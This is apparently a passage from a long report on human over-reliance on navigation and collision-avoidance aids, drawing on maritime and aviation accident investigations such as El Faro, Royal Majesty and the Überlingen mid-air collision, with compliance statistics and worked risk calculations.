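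The cargo ship *El Faro* left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the evening of 29 September 2015. About 36 hours later it sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin, and all 33 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered the ship's voyage recorder, which held 26 hours of data and conversation from the bridge. Because of this recording, the NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) is unusually detailed about what the officers knew and when.

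The captain favoured a program called the Bon Voyage System (BVS), which mapped the hurricane's position and forecast track, along with winds, air pressure and coloured bands for wave height. Its brochure described it as a voyage optimisation system, but in the NTSB's account the captain chose the route himself. He planned to take his usual direct line to San Juan, and he and the chief mate made two small changes that they expected would take the ship south of the storm. The accident is therefore evidence about relying on a routing program's data rather than about accepting a route from it.

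BVS took its storm data from the US National Hurricane Center, whose advisories also reached the bridge directly as text on a satellite terminal. The storm data in a BVS file were usually about six hours behind the latest advisory when the file arrived. On the morning of 30 September, a fault at the supplier caused the file to repeat the previous storm track, so its data were at least 12 hours old. The supplier also offered an update with current storm data about half an hour after each regular file, but the ship had not requested it.

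The files went only to the captain's email address, and he had to download them and forward them to the bridge. At 17:47 on 30 September he downloaded one whose storm data matched an advisory from 10:53 that morning. The satellite terminal printed a new advisory at 22:53. The next file arrived at 23:02, but he did not download it until 04:45 the next morning. The NTSB later checked the forecasts for 08:00 on 1 October, shortly after the sinking, against the hurricane's actual position and winds. The morning forecast had misplaced the centre by 62 miles and put the winds 30 knots too low. The late-evening forecast was wrong by 25 miles and 5 knots.

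The crew had other recent sources. The NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, an illustrated digest of the report, lists satellite radio, the Weather Channel, two warnings from a Coast Guard aircraft and emails from the captain of a sister ship, who reported a gust of 100 knots. But BVS was easier to use. Weener (2018), an NTSB member, told Congress that the crew's two main sources, BVS and the satellite terminal, presented the weather in different formats. The terminal gave coordinates as text, which an officer had to plot by hand to see what they meant for the route.

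After the 22:53 advisory, the third mate calculated that at 04:00 the ship would be 22 miles from the centre of the hurricane. He phoned the captain twice and suggested turning south. The second mate phoned at 01:20 with a similar proposal. The captain kept to the planned course despite both mates' suggestions. At 05:03, when he had both the newest advisory and the old BVS file, he complained of "conflicting reports as to where the center of the storm is". The NTSB thinks he most likely did not realise that one source was older than the other.

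The NTSB concluded that the ship received enough weather information but that the captain did not use the most current. It included this failure in the probable cause, along with his insufficient action to avoid the hurricane and his late decision to muster the crew. It also found that the company had no effective training in BVS. But it did not attribute the loss to over-reliance on the program in any of its 81 findings. It said only that old data may partly explain the captain's confidence. It also considered pressure to keep to the schedule, his survival of earlier storms, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Flooding through an open hatch and the loss of engine power also contributed to the sinking.

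The US Coast Guard's investigators put more weight on the software, concluding that the captain and deck officers relied primarily on BVS and were unaware of its delay (quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*). That fits the captain better than the third mate, who used the text advisory to calculate the danger. The old data cannot fully explain the captain's decision either, because by 23:13 the third mate had told him over the phone what the new data meant.

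### A route check is only as good as its settings

ECDIS can check a route from any source against the electronic chart. The software searches a strip on each side of the planned line and lists the places where the ship would cross water that is too shallow or pass too near a wreck, rock or other danger. The result depends on the officer's settings. The cross-track distance fixes the width of the strip, and the safety contour marks the boundary between safe and unsafe water. UK Hydrographic Office guidance (Admiralty, 2026) describes the contour as the most critical setting for preventing a grounding. Officers should base it on the ship's draught, the clearance needed under the keel and the quality of the chart data.

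Suppose a loaded ship draws 8 metres and its planned route crosses a bank with 6 metres of water over it. If the safety contour is still set to 5 metres from a voyage without cargo, the route check will not flag the bank. It will also not flag a rock 0.3 miles from the planned line if the cross-track distance is set to 0.1 miles. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Lessons learned use of ECDIS maps and route planning* describes a ship that stayed within its planned cross-track limits and still came very close to a bank. Even with correct settings, the check depends on the survey behind the chart, which is why *Impact of Chart Data Accuracy on the Safety of Navigation* examines the risk in water that the chart shows as safe.

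Overcautious settings cause a different problem by making real dangers harder to see. The Nautical Institute's *ECDIS unassisted grounding* (2015) describes a ship whose safety contour was at the manufacturer's default of 30 metres. The company's formula, one and a half times the sum of the draught and the extra depth to which a moving ship sinks, gave about 13 metres. With that setting, ECDIS would have used the next deeper contour on the chart, at 20 metres, and the real dangers along the route would have stood out much better.

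An automatic route check can also flag a danger among so many other warnings that it is easy to miss. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB, 2017) reported that before the cargo ship *Muros* grounded off the English coast, the second officer changed the route and looked it over on a small-scale chart. The automatic check flagged the sandbank that the new route crossed. The UK P&I Club's *ECDIS-related accidents and the human element* puts the total number of warnings at about 3,000, many of them for stretches where a pilot would be on board. Reading them all at five seconds each would take more than four hours, and the officer had changed the route less than three hours before the ship grounded. MAIB also noted that the officers reportedly did not know the password for the alarm settings, and that the crew thought the resulting lack of alarms was beneficial.

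Looking at the chart is not a reliable substitute for the automatic check. The *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin* from Australia's maritime regulator, AMSA, describes how a minor route change took the container ship *Kea Trader* over an isolated danger near New Caledonia. The crew had zoomed in so far that the danger symbol appeared to lie off the track, and nobody independently checked the route.

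### More time, but weaker feedback

The students who used the Caskade collision adviser had eight seconds to respond. A master may have hours or days to examine a proposed route, and can ask for a second forecast or consult someone ashore. But the master must decide before the ship passes the last place where it can leave the route. *El Faro* could have taken one channel to shelter behind the Bahamas on the afternoon of 30 September, or turned south through another at about 02:00 the next morning. At 02:47 the second mate told the lookout that they were "pretty much committed now".

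Errors in a route are also harder to see. An officer can take compass bearings of an approaching ship, but nobody on board can observe the waves the ship will meet tomorrow. Comparing two sources helps only if they are independent. On *El Faro*, BVS and the satellite terminal carried the same agency's forecasts, so comparing them could show which was older but not whether both were wrong. Most forecasting models predicted that Joaquin would move west or northwest, but the European weather centre's model, after its first two runs, correctly predicted a southwest track. A master who saw both predictions would at least have known that the experts' models differed.

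After the voyage, the master knows how the chosen route turned out but not how the others would have. A safe arrival looks like a success even if the ship passed through a danger that happened to cause no harm. Wasted fuel is nearly as hard to notice. Suppose an optimiser's routes use 3% more fuel than the best alternative, about the same penalty as the southern route in the pilots' second case. If weather and loading make fuel use on otherwise similar voyages vary with a standard deviation of 10%, a company would need about 175 voyages on each kind of route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

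A company could learn faster by using the optimiser to recalculate the rejected routes with the actual weather. This would show how often an old or mistaken forecast had led to the wrong choice. It would not reveal a hazard missing from the cost function, because the recalculation would omit it too.

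## What do shipping accidents show about over-reliance?

Accident reports describe officers who trusted a wrong display over better evidence, but the reports cannot show how often this happens. They also describe officers who were tired, distracted or barely using the aid, and some writers blame over-reliance for those accidents too.

### A loose cable off Bermuda

On the night of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about \$7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to an antenna cable.

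The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at about noon the day before. Its autopilot followed a planned track using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the antenna cable came loose and the receiver lost the satellite signals, at first briefly and then for good. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot therefore stopped correcting for wind and current, which pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a knot.

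The receiver chirped for one second, then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters for the rest of the voyage. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer of the watch sat, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. It also marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer of the autopilot had not programmed it to read that mark.

As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable failed, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched however far the ship drifted. The officers also plotted a position on the paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took it from the same receiver.

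The crew could have checked the ship's position independently with Loran-C, which uses radio stations ashore. Loran-C showed the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. But the ship was probably more than ten miles off track by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately compared them.

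The chief officer checked the radar for a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45 an echo appeared at roughly the expected time, bearing and distance. It probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. The lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy in the lane but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Just before the ship grounded at 22:25, the master switched on the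 other radar at the 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away.

The NTSB included the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge in the probable cause, along with inadequate training, poor system design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The evidence for over-reliance is unusually good because, in addition to the grounding itself, the second officer gave the GPS position as one reason he discounted the missing buoy, which is automation bias.

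The officers also relied on the alarm's silence, and they had some reason to. When the GPS signal had dropped out on earlier voyages, the position alarm had usually sounded while the map jumped about on the radar screen. Those episodes taught them to expect an alarm with a GPS fault, but could not have taught them that one kind of fault would leave the alarm silent. The NTSB called this habit of using a backup alarm as the main check "primary/backup inversion", a term it borrowed from the researchers Wiener and Curry.

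The NTSB cited the 1993 experiment with the four dials to explain the poor monitoring. But the people in that experiment were busy, whereas the second officer had two lookouts and good weather. Underload, or having too little to do, may be a better explanation. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator could lose interest in monitoring a system that worked faultlessly.

The echo sounder could still have prevented the grounding. At sea the officers normally set its alarm to 3 metres of water under the keel, but that night it was set to 0, as it would be in harbour. At 3 metres, the alarm might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the ship grounded. The wrong setting contributed to the accident regardless of how much the officers trusted the GPS.

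### Two groundings with an electronic chart

MAIB's *Grounding of the general cargo vessel Priscilla* (2019) and *Grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) describe two ships, both about 90 metres long, that grounded off Scotland with ECDIS running. The table compares their officers on watch with the second officer of *Royal Majesty*.

| | *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | *Priscilla*, 2018 | *Kaami*, 2020 |
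|---|---|---|---|
| What the officer trusted | GPS position on the radar map | Radar picture without a chart | The master's planned route |
| Others on the bridge | Two lookouts | Nobody | One lookout |
| Rest | About nine hours' sleep, by his own account | May have fallen asleep on watch | Probably fatigued |
| Depth warning | Alarm at the harbour setting | Sounded seconds before impact | Alarm sound off |
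| Radio warnings | One call, not urgent and perhaps unheard | Two | One |

Chan and colleagues attribute the *Priscilla* grounding partly to automation complacency, but the facts fit that explanation only loosely. When the officer came on watch at 02:00, the autopilot was following the ECDIS route and correcting for the tide. He switched to a simpler autopilot that only held a heading, sat down out of reach of the instruments and watched music videos on his phone. For about two hours he did not check the ship's position while the tide carried it south. He may have assumed that the autopilot would keep the ship on track, but he would also have missed the drift if he had been bored or asleep. Critics of the term "complacency" would point out that the missed drift is the main evidence for it here.

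At about 04:00 he saw on the radar that the ship was off track and decided to steer between two islands ahead. There was a reef between them, which the radar did not show because it was under water. The ECDIS would have shown it, and so would the radar's chart overlay, but he switched the overlay on only when a second radio warning came, with the rocks half a mile away. He relied too much on the radar picture, but he could have avoided the accident by using more of the ship's automation.

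On *Kaami* the master planned the route alone in two hours or less. The safety contour was set at 5 metres, although the ship's draught was 5.4 metres at the stern, so the ship could touch bottom in water that ECDIS displayed as safe. Even with that setting, the automatic check would have found the danger. When MAIB ran it on the leg where the ship grounded, the check listed 15 errors, including two isolated dangers. MAIB concluded that nobody had run the check before departure. Company procedures assigned planning to the chief officer and approval to the master, but did not specify who should check a plan the master had made.

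At 01:35 someone on a fishing vessel radioed that *Kaami* was heading into shoal water. The chief officer thanked the caller and said he would alter course in the next few minutes. He then made the 10° turn already in the plan, and the ship hit the rocks six minutes after the call. This resembles automation bias, because he apparently gave the route on the screen more weight than a direct warning. But the master had drawn that route, and a pencil line on a paper chart might have misled the chief officer just as easily. Fatigue could also explain why he did not check the route again, since he kept watch for 12 hours a day at sea and supervised the cargo in port.

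Other groundings fit the idea of over-reliance even less well. According to MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Ruyter* (2018), the master of *Ruyter* had left the bridge empty, with the watch alarm off, when the ship hit Rathlin Island in 2017, so nobody was there to compare sources of information. *BBC Marmara* grounded in 2021 in the same strait as *Kaami*. MAIB's *BBC Marmara report and safety flyer published* (2023) announced a flyer on accidents in which crews had bypassed navigational safeguards. A crew that switches off a safeguard is not over-relying on it, although the crew then depends more on everything else.

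### Watching ordinary voyages

Investigators wanted to know whether such cases were typical. Since 2008 they had repeatedly found that officers used ECDIS differently from how its designers intended, according to the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board's *Application and usability of ECDIS*. In 2018 Danish and British investigators observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters. They also interviewed 155 users, according to MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*, and their joint study came out in 2021.

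They found the same mismatch on these voyages. Officers valued ECDIS mainly because it continuously showed the ship's position, and many used only its basic functions. They could load a route or add a waypoint, but most struggled to explain the safety settings, alerts or possible sensor errors. *From Paper to Digital*, a survey of 154 working seafarers, also found that crews applied the safety settings inconsistently, though most respondents thought ECDIS made navigation safer.

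Officers trusted some parts of the system too little and others too much. In confined waters the alarms sounded so often that some users disabled or silenced them, and others acknowledged them without investigating. In a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners' Club, which DMAIB quotes, 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigation. The same alarms may be vital to a lone officer on a coastal passage at night, but accident investigators had found crews sailing with them disabled on such passages too.

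The displayed position, by contrast, was usually right. Checking it against other sources so rarely revealed a discrepancy that some officers thought the checks did more harm than good. Only officers who had experienced a chart error or an unannounced loss of satellite accuracy fully understood why the checks were needed. This matches the laboratory finding that people check an aid more after they have seen it fail.

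Some masters, managers and pilots complained that officers looked at the screen instead of out of the window. In open water, however, the observers found that officers seldom looked at the ECDIS because little on it was changing. Some officers said the ECDIS gave them more time to look outside, since they no longer had to walk to the chart table. The complaint may therefore be exaggerated, although officers were probably more careful than usual with an accident investigator on the bridge.

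The study gives good reasons to think that the habits described in accident reports are widespread. But it relied on interviews and observation and did not measure what share of officers had each habit or how often the habit led to danger.

### Collisions and the CPA figure

A small bearing error can distort the CPA figure, as a wrong speed did in the earlier crossing example. If the same ship is 6 miles away on a collision course and closing at 17 knots, it comes 0.85 miles nearer in three minutes. If the radar's bearing error changes by half a degree in that time, the ship appears to have moved about 80 metres sideways. A straight line through the two measured positions then gives a CPA of about 0.3 miles instead of zero. ARPA reduces this error by averaging over many sweeps.

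Accidents often happen because officers don't use radar at all. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine casualties in which misuse or non-use of radar was the most common problem involving knowledge of equipment. In *AIS-assisted collisions*, Bruce Liu of the insurer Gard describes four collisions, and in all of them officers failed to track the other vessel by radar.

The deadliest of these collisions, between the tanker *Sanchi* and the bulk carrier *CF Crystal* in the East China Sea in January 2018, killed 32 people on the tanker. According to the investigation that Liu summarises, the tanker's AIS took its course and speed from a speed log that disagreed with the ship's GPS. At one point it was transmitting a course of 021° at 8.8 knots when the tanker was making about 358° at 10.5 knots. Anyone using the transmitted figures to predict the tanker's position ten minutes ahead would have been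 wrong by about 0.7 miles.

The officers on the bulk carrier *CF Crystal* relied solely on the tanker's AIS data to check the CPA. This was a clear case of over-reliance, since their own radar could have given them an independent figure. The tanker's officers made a different mistake by not selecting *CF Crystal* on either radar or AIS, so they had no CPA figure to rely on.

Officers can also be misled when AIS shows nothing. In July 2024 a bulk carrier bound for Subic Bay in the Philippines hit one of two tankers that were transferring cargo at anchor. Neither tanker's AIS signal appeared on the bulk carrier's displays until about a minute before the collision. Their radar echoes had been visible for 40 minutes, but the officer of the watch made an omission error by judging the risk of collision mainly from AIS data on the ECDIS.

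The label fits less well for a 2022 collision in the Yellow Sea, in which 11 people on a fishing vessel died, because the AIS data did reveal the danger. About seven minutes before the collision, the fishing vessel's predicted CPA and TCPA came within the limits of 0.3 miles and 12 minutes, but the bulk carrier's officers took another three minutes to select the vessel on the radar. They may have been relying on AIS instead of keeping a lookout, but they were slow to respond once it indicated danger. The 0.3-mile limit also left no room for a tracking error as large as the one in the radar example.

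Interference with satellite signals can make several displays wrong at once. Jamming drowns out the signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the receiver may show a wrong position without any warning. Liu warns that interference in conflict zones increasingly affects AIS, because ships broadcast positions from their satellite receivers. If spoofing shifts two ships' positions by the same amount, the displayed distance between them is still right, but if it shifts only one by half a mile, AIS can show a safe pass between ships that are about to collide.

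Radar does not depend on satellites, so an officer near land can check the satellite position by laying the radar picture over the electronic chart. If the coastlines don't match, the satellite position may be wrong. A second display that uses the same receiver can't reveal the error, as the hourly plots on *Royal Majesty* showed. A jammed receiver may also fall back on dead reckoning, as that ship's receiver did when its cable came loose.

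### The voyages that nobody investigates

Accident files don't include the voyages on which officers relied on their aids just as much but arrived safely. MAIB recorded 194 groundings of small cargo ships in UK waters between 2008 and 2017, but fully investigated only nine. Six of the nine ships were on passage, and on five of those six the watch alarm was off and there was no additional lookout.

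Those five cases do not show how dangerous this way of keeping watch is. Let $q$ be the share of comparable watches that officers keep alone with the alarm off. If the six investigated groundings are typical, the risk on those watches relative to others is

$$\frac{5/q}{1/(1-q)} = \frac{5(1-q)}{q}.$$

If officers keep half of their watches with the alarm off, the risk of grounding is five times as high on those watches as on the others. If they keep five in six watches with it off, the risk is the same, and at 90% the ships with the alarm off would ground less often. The accident reports do not give the share of watches kept with the alarm off, and six cases would be too few for a reliable answer even if they did.

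Estimates of over-reliance based on accident investigations miss the cases that caused no accident. The NTSB suggested that *Royal Majesty*'s officers may have come to believe, after three and a half years of reliable GPS positions, that they did not need to check them against a second source. If so, they had probably skipped that check on many earlier voyages, none of which led to an investigation.

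Confidential reporting cannot fill the gap. The *Annual Digest of Reports and Insight Articles* from CHIRP Maritime, a British charity that collects safety reports, counts 330 reports in 2025 on subjects from navigation to unpaid wages. There is no matching count of voyages from which to calculate a rate, and an officer who never notices an aid's error cannot report it.

Hindsight makes missed signs look more obvious than they were. On *Royal Majesty*, the yellow light should not have caused much alarm, because the buoys in the traffic lanes also flash yellow. The red lights were much stronger evidence that the ship was off course, because they came from radio towers about 30 miles from the lanes, where ships could not normally see them. A fishing vessel had radioed a cruise ship in the area, but the Coast Guard judged that the call would not have alerted the second officer to any danger.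 To judge how much a sign should have worried an officer, an investigator needs to know how often it also appears when a ship is on track.

Counting the reports that mention over-reliance would not show how common it is, because investigators use the term inconsistently. The NTSB used it for *Royal Majesty* but not for *El Faro*, whose captain also favoured one source over more current information. The findings in these accidents also concern radar, AIS, satellite positions and ECDIS, not camera lookouts or manoeuvre advisers, so they are only indirect evidence of how officers would respond to a recommended turn.

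To calculate a rate, researchers would need to count the occasions when an aid was wrong and the officer had a way to find out. Using voyage recorders like the one from *El Faro*, they could take a random sample of uneventful voyages, find each case in which a nearby ship's AIS course differed clearly from its radar track, and count how often the officer noticed. They could then compare ships that had accidents with similar ships that passed safely through the same waters at the same time of night, to find out whether over-reliance made an accident more likely.

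Unsafe settings would be easier to count, because inspectors could record the safety contour and draught of every ship they board. *Kaami* passed an internal audit a month before it grounded, but the auditor did not check the safety contour and had never sailed with ECDIS as the main means of navigation.

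## What has aviation learned from traffic alerts and conflict detectors?

Pilots are safer following a collision-avoidance system's instruction at once than first working out whether it is right. In European radar data, however, they fully followed only about half of these instructions, so too little compliance can be the larger danger in a cockpit. Air traffic controllers, who have more time, face a different problem. In a simulator, experienced controllers detected a conflict better without an aid than with an imperfect one. A ship's officer is usually in a position closer to the controller's than the pilot's.

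### Half a minute and two crews

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft through their radio transponders. When one of them becomes a possible threat, the crew hear "traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory prompts them to look for the other aircraft and get ready. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, tells pilots in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002) not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. If the danger grows, the crew receive a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", which concerns only vertical speed and never calls for a turn. TCAS recalculates every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the resolution advisory.

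If both crews need an advisory and both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange data and choose opposite directions, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". According to the *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the software assumes that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A level aircraft needs about three more seconds to reach the usual target of 1,500 feet a minute. If the advisory comes 36 seconds before the paths cross, the aircraft will have moved about 740 feet from its original height by the time they do. If the pilot first spends another 15 seconds assessing the situation, the aircraft will have moved only about half as far.

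In the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, a check took some of the officer's time and attention. A pilot who checks a collision-avoidance advisory before following it loses hundreds of feet of separation, and the check may not improve the decision. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federations of pilots' and controllers' associations (IFALPA and IFATCA), warns that the aircraft a pilot can see is not necessarily the one on the display. A pilot who does nothing also puts the other crew at risk, because the other crew's advisory provides only half of the planned separation. The one exception, according to SKYbrary, is when following the advisory would itself endanger the aircraft.

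### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying west to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying north to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and the radar and radio recordings in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

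| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Pilot starts to descend, and "climb" advisory sounds | "Descend" advisory sounds |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 33 | Copilot points out the "climb" advisory | |
| 30 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | |
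| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 27 | Pilot pushes forward again | |
| 22 | | "Increase descent" advisory sounds |
| 13 | | Crew tell the controller about their TCAS descent |
| 8 | "Increase climb" advisory sounds | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev crew could see the Boeing on their display and had been discussing it for more than a minute and a half before the traffic advisory. The controller's order to descend reached them seven seconds before the resolution advisory, so the pilot was already pushing the nose down when they heard "climb". When the copilot, who had no duties on that flight, pointed out that the instructions conflicted, the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot then hesitated for a few seconds, until the controller repeated the order. The copilot mentioned the advisory again eight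 seconds before the collision.

More time to assess the situation might not have helped the Tupolev crew. The controller told them that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on their left. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them. The Boeing crew followed both of their advisories, but the aircraft still collided because the Tupolev was descending too. If the Tupolev had stayed at its original height, the Boeing's first advisory would have taken the Boeing roughly 700 feet below it.

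According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew followed his order instead of the TCAS advisory to climb. It also found that the rules on TCAS from international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes how regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the ambiguous international rules differently. The crew should have climbed, but nobody had made it clear enough whether the controller or TCAS took priority for them to act on it in seconds. The air traffic company had also tolerated night shifts on which one controller worked while the other rested.

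The conflict between the two sources was not unique to that night. In a bulletin from the same month, EUROCONTROL (2002) described a controller who realised late that a Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 were approaching head-on at the same height. He told the 737's crew to descend. A few seconds later, TCAS issued coordinated advisories, including one for the ATR 72 to descend. Its pilot followed the advisory and immediately told the controller. The rule is clearer now, and according to the Swiss aviation office's *Resolution advisories* (FOCA, 2025), pilots must obey an advisory immediately even if it contradicts air traffic control.

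### Too slow, too weak or the wrong way

Pilots have not responded consistently to TCAS advisories, even though the rule is clear. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. For 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, they compared the aircraft's vertical speed with what the advisory required. They used two methods of comparison, which gave very different results.

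| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The pilots' and controllers' federations publicised the Method A figures, and Air Freight News reported that more than a third of pilots had done the opposite of what they were told. Most of those pilots had probably just been slow to respond. About two thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, typically to crews climbing or descending fast towards a height the controller had assigned. Method A uses only the vertical speed at the eight-second mark, while Method B also accounts for the initial speed, a five-second reaction and the acceleration pilots are expected to use.

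If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when the crew receive an advisory to level off, a pilot who responds exactly as the software assumes will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute eight seconds later. Method A can count this correct response as flying the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski found that the share of advisories to stop climbing that Method A classed as opposite fell from 42% at eight seconds to 14% among those that lasted at least sixteen. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* leaves open which method is better and suggests that data recorded on board may be needed to decide. For wrong-way responses, though, Method B is clearly more credible.

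Method B still shows a problem, especially where the crew had to start a manoeuvre from level flight, as at Überlingen. Of 38 such crews who received a "climb" or "descend" advisory, only 2 followed it fully, 11 responded too weakly, and 24 made no change that the radar could detect. The sample is small, and the radar data update only every four seconds, but that delay cannot easily explain so many missing responses.

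Following the advisory appears to help. In close encounters with a "climb" or "descend" advisory, the average vertical separation as measured by Method A was about 450 feet when the pilot followed the advisory, 310 feet when the pilot responded too weakly and 230 feet when the pilot did the opposite. The first average comes from only five cases. The researchers also left out encounters in which the aircraft passed more than 1,000 feet apart, which may have removed some of the most successful responses.

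The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, pilots had not followed 15% of advisories, and the main reason, given in 45% of these cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. Visual contact cannot be the whole explanation, because Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where it is harder to see the other aircraft in time. Another likely reason is that many advisories to level off seem unnecessary to crews who were about to do so anyway. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often wait to level off until they reach their assigned height.

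Such a habit would be hard to unlearn from experience, because a weak response almost never ends in a collision. IATA counts three mid-air collisions between 2016 and 2025, in which 69 people died. Pilots can learn from feedback based on recordings that they responded slowly, even when there were no visible consequences. According to its annual report for 2025, IATA has built Method B into a data-sharing platform that lets airlines compare their crews' responses with those of other airlines' crews, but the report gives no new compliance rate.

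### Controllers with a conflict detector

Air traffic controllers use software that predicts, often minutes ahead, which aircraft will come too close to each other. They can check a prediction and choose their own solution, so over-reliance is a greater concern than in the cockpit.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested such an aid with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulation represented "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots and controllers share decisions about separation. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. This result extends the pattern from the four-dial experiment, which Parasuraman also led, to professionals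 doing a version of their own job. It concerns only one particular conflict, so it does not give a general rate of missed conflicts.

An aid with this weakness can still be worth having. Suppose controllers find 90% of conflicts unaided, 99% of those that an aid flags and only 50% of those it misses. If the aid flags a share $s$ of all conflicts, controllers do better with it when

$$0.99s + 0.50(1-s) > 0.90,$$

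which means that it must flag at least 82% of them. With an aid that flags 95%, controllers would find about 97% of all conflicts, although they would do much worse than before on the few that the aid missed. The figures are hypothetical, but they show why a manager has to know both how often the aid fails and how well people cope when it does.

Even an aid that works as designed may take some attention away from other aircraft. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, studied cases from 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft over Sweden lost the required separation although the detection tool worked correctly. They suggest that controllers may have less time to search for conflicts themselves when they examine the potential conflicts the tool presents, and vice versa, but they did not measure this effect. A ship's officer could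 face the same trade-off when a manoeuvre adviser highlights one ship while a fishing boat approaches from another direction.

### Why a ship's officer should not simply obey

Pilots have good reason to follow a TCAS advisory at once, but most of the conditions that justify this do not hold at sea.

| | Aircraft with TCAS | Ship with a manoeuvre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 36 seconds at Überlingen | Up to 24 minutes in the Gothenburg trials |
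| Number of parties | No advisory in the European radar data involved more than one threat | Often several ships, with conflicting duties towards them |
| Coordination | Systems choose opposite directions when both crews get advisories | AIM assumes that other ships keep their course and speed |
| Standardisation | Europe requires the same software version, and advisories use fixed words | Makers use their own methods, and officers choose the limits |
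| Authority | Pilots must obey, even against a controller | Officers remain responsible under the COLREGs |

The most serious difference is the lack of coordination between advisers on different ships. Suppose two ships are 6 miles apart on opposite courses, each making 12 knots, and will pass starboard to starboard with 0.3 miles between them. An adviser on the first ship recommends a 10° turn to port, which would increase the distance to 0.82 miles if the second ship held its course. An adviser on the second ship recommends a 16° turn to starboard, which would give a port-to-port pass at 0.54 miles if the first ship held its course. Either turn alone would satisfy a 0.5-mile limit. If both officers follow the recommendations at the same moment, the predicted CPA is about 27 metres, which for two large ships means a collision.

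The COLREGs are meant to prevent this by having both ships in a head-on meeting turn to starboard. They coordinate ships without an exchange of data, as long as everyone classifies the encounter the same way and applies the rule. The first adviser in the example breaks that rule. In the Gothenburg trials, before accepting AIM's turn to port, an officer had to judge whether the oncoming ship would turn into the same water. A rule requiring immediate obedience would remove that judgement.

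Coordination is incomplete in the air as well. In the European data, both aircraft received an advisory in only 172 of 1,084 encounters, and SKYbrary reports that an average of 122 flights a day operated with TCAS out of service. An advisory can still work when only one crew acts, because the other aircraft usually keeps to a predictable path under a controller's direction, whereas normally no controller directs every ship in a crowded strait.

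The case for obeying without checking is also weaker at sea because there is more time. Twenty-four minutes is 40 times as long as the crews had at Überlingen. An officer can use ten of those minutes to take compass bearings and still have time to make a large turn. Checking therefore reduces separation much less at sea than in the air, and it can reveal a wrong speed or a lost target before the ship turns.

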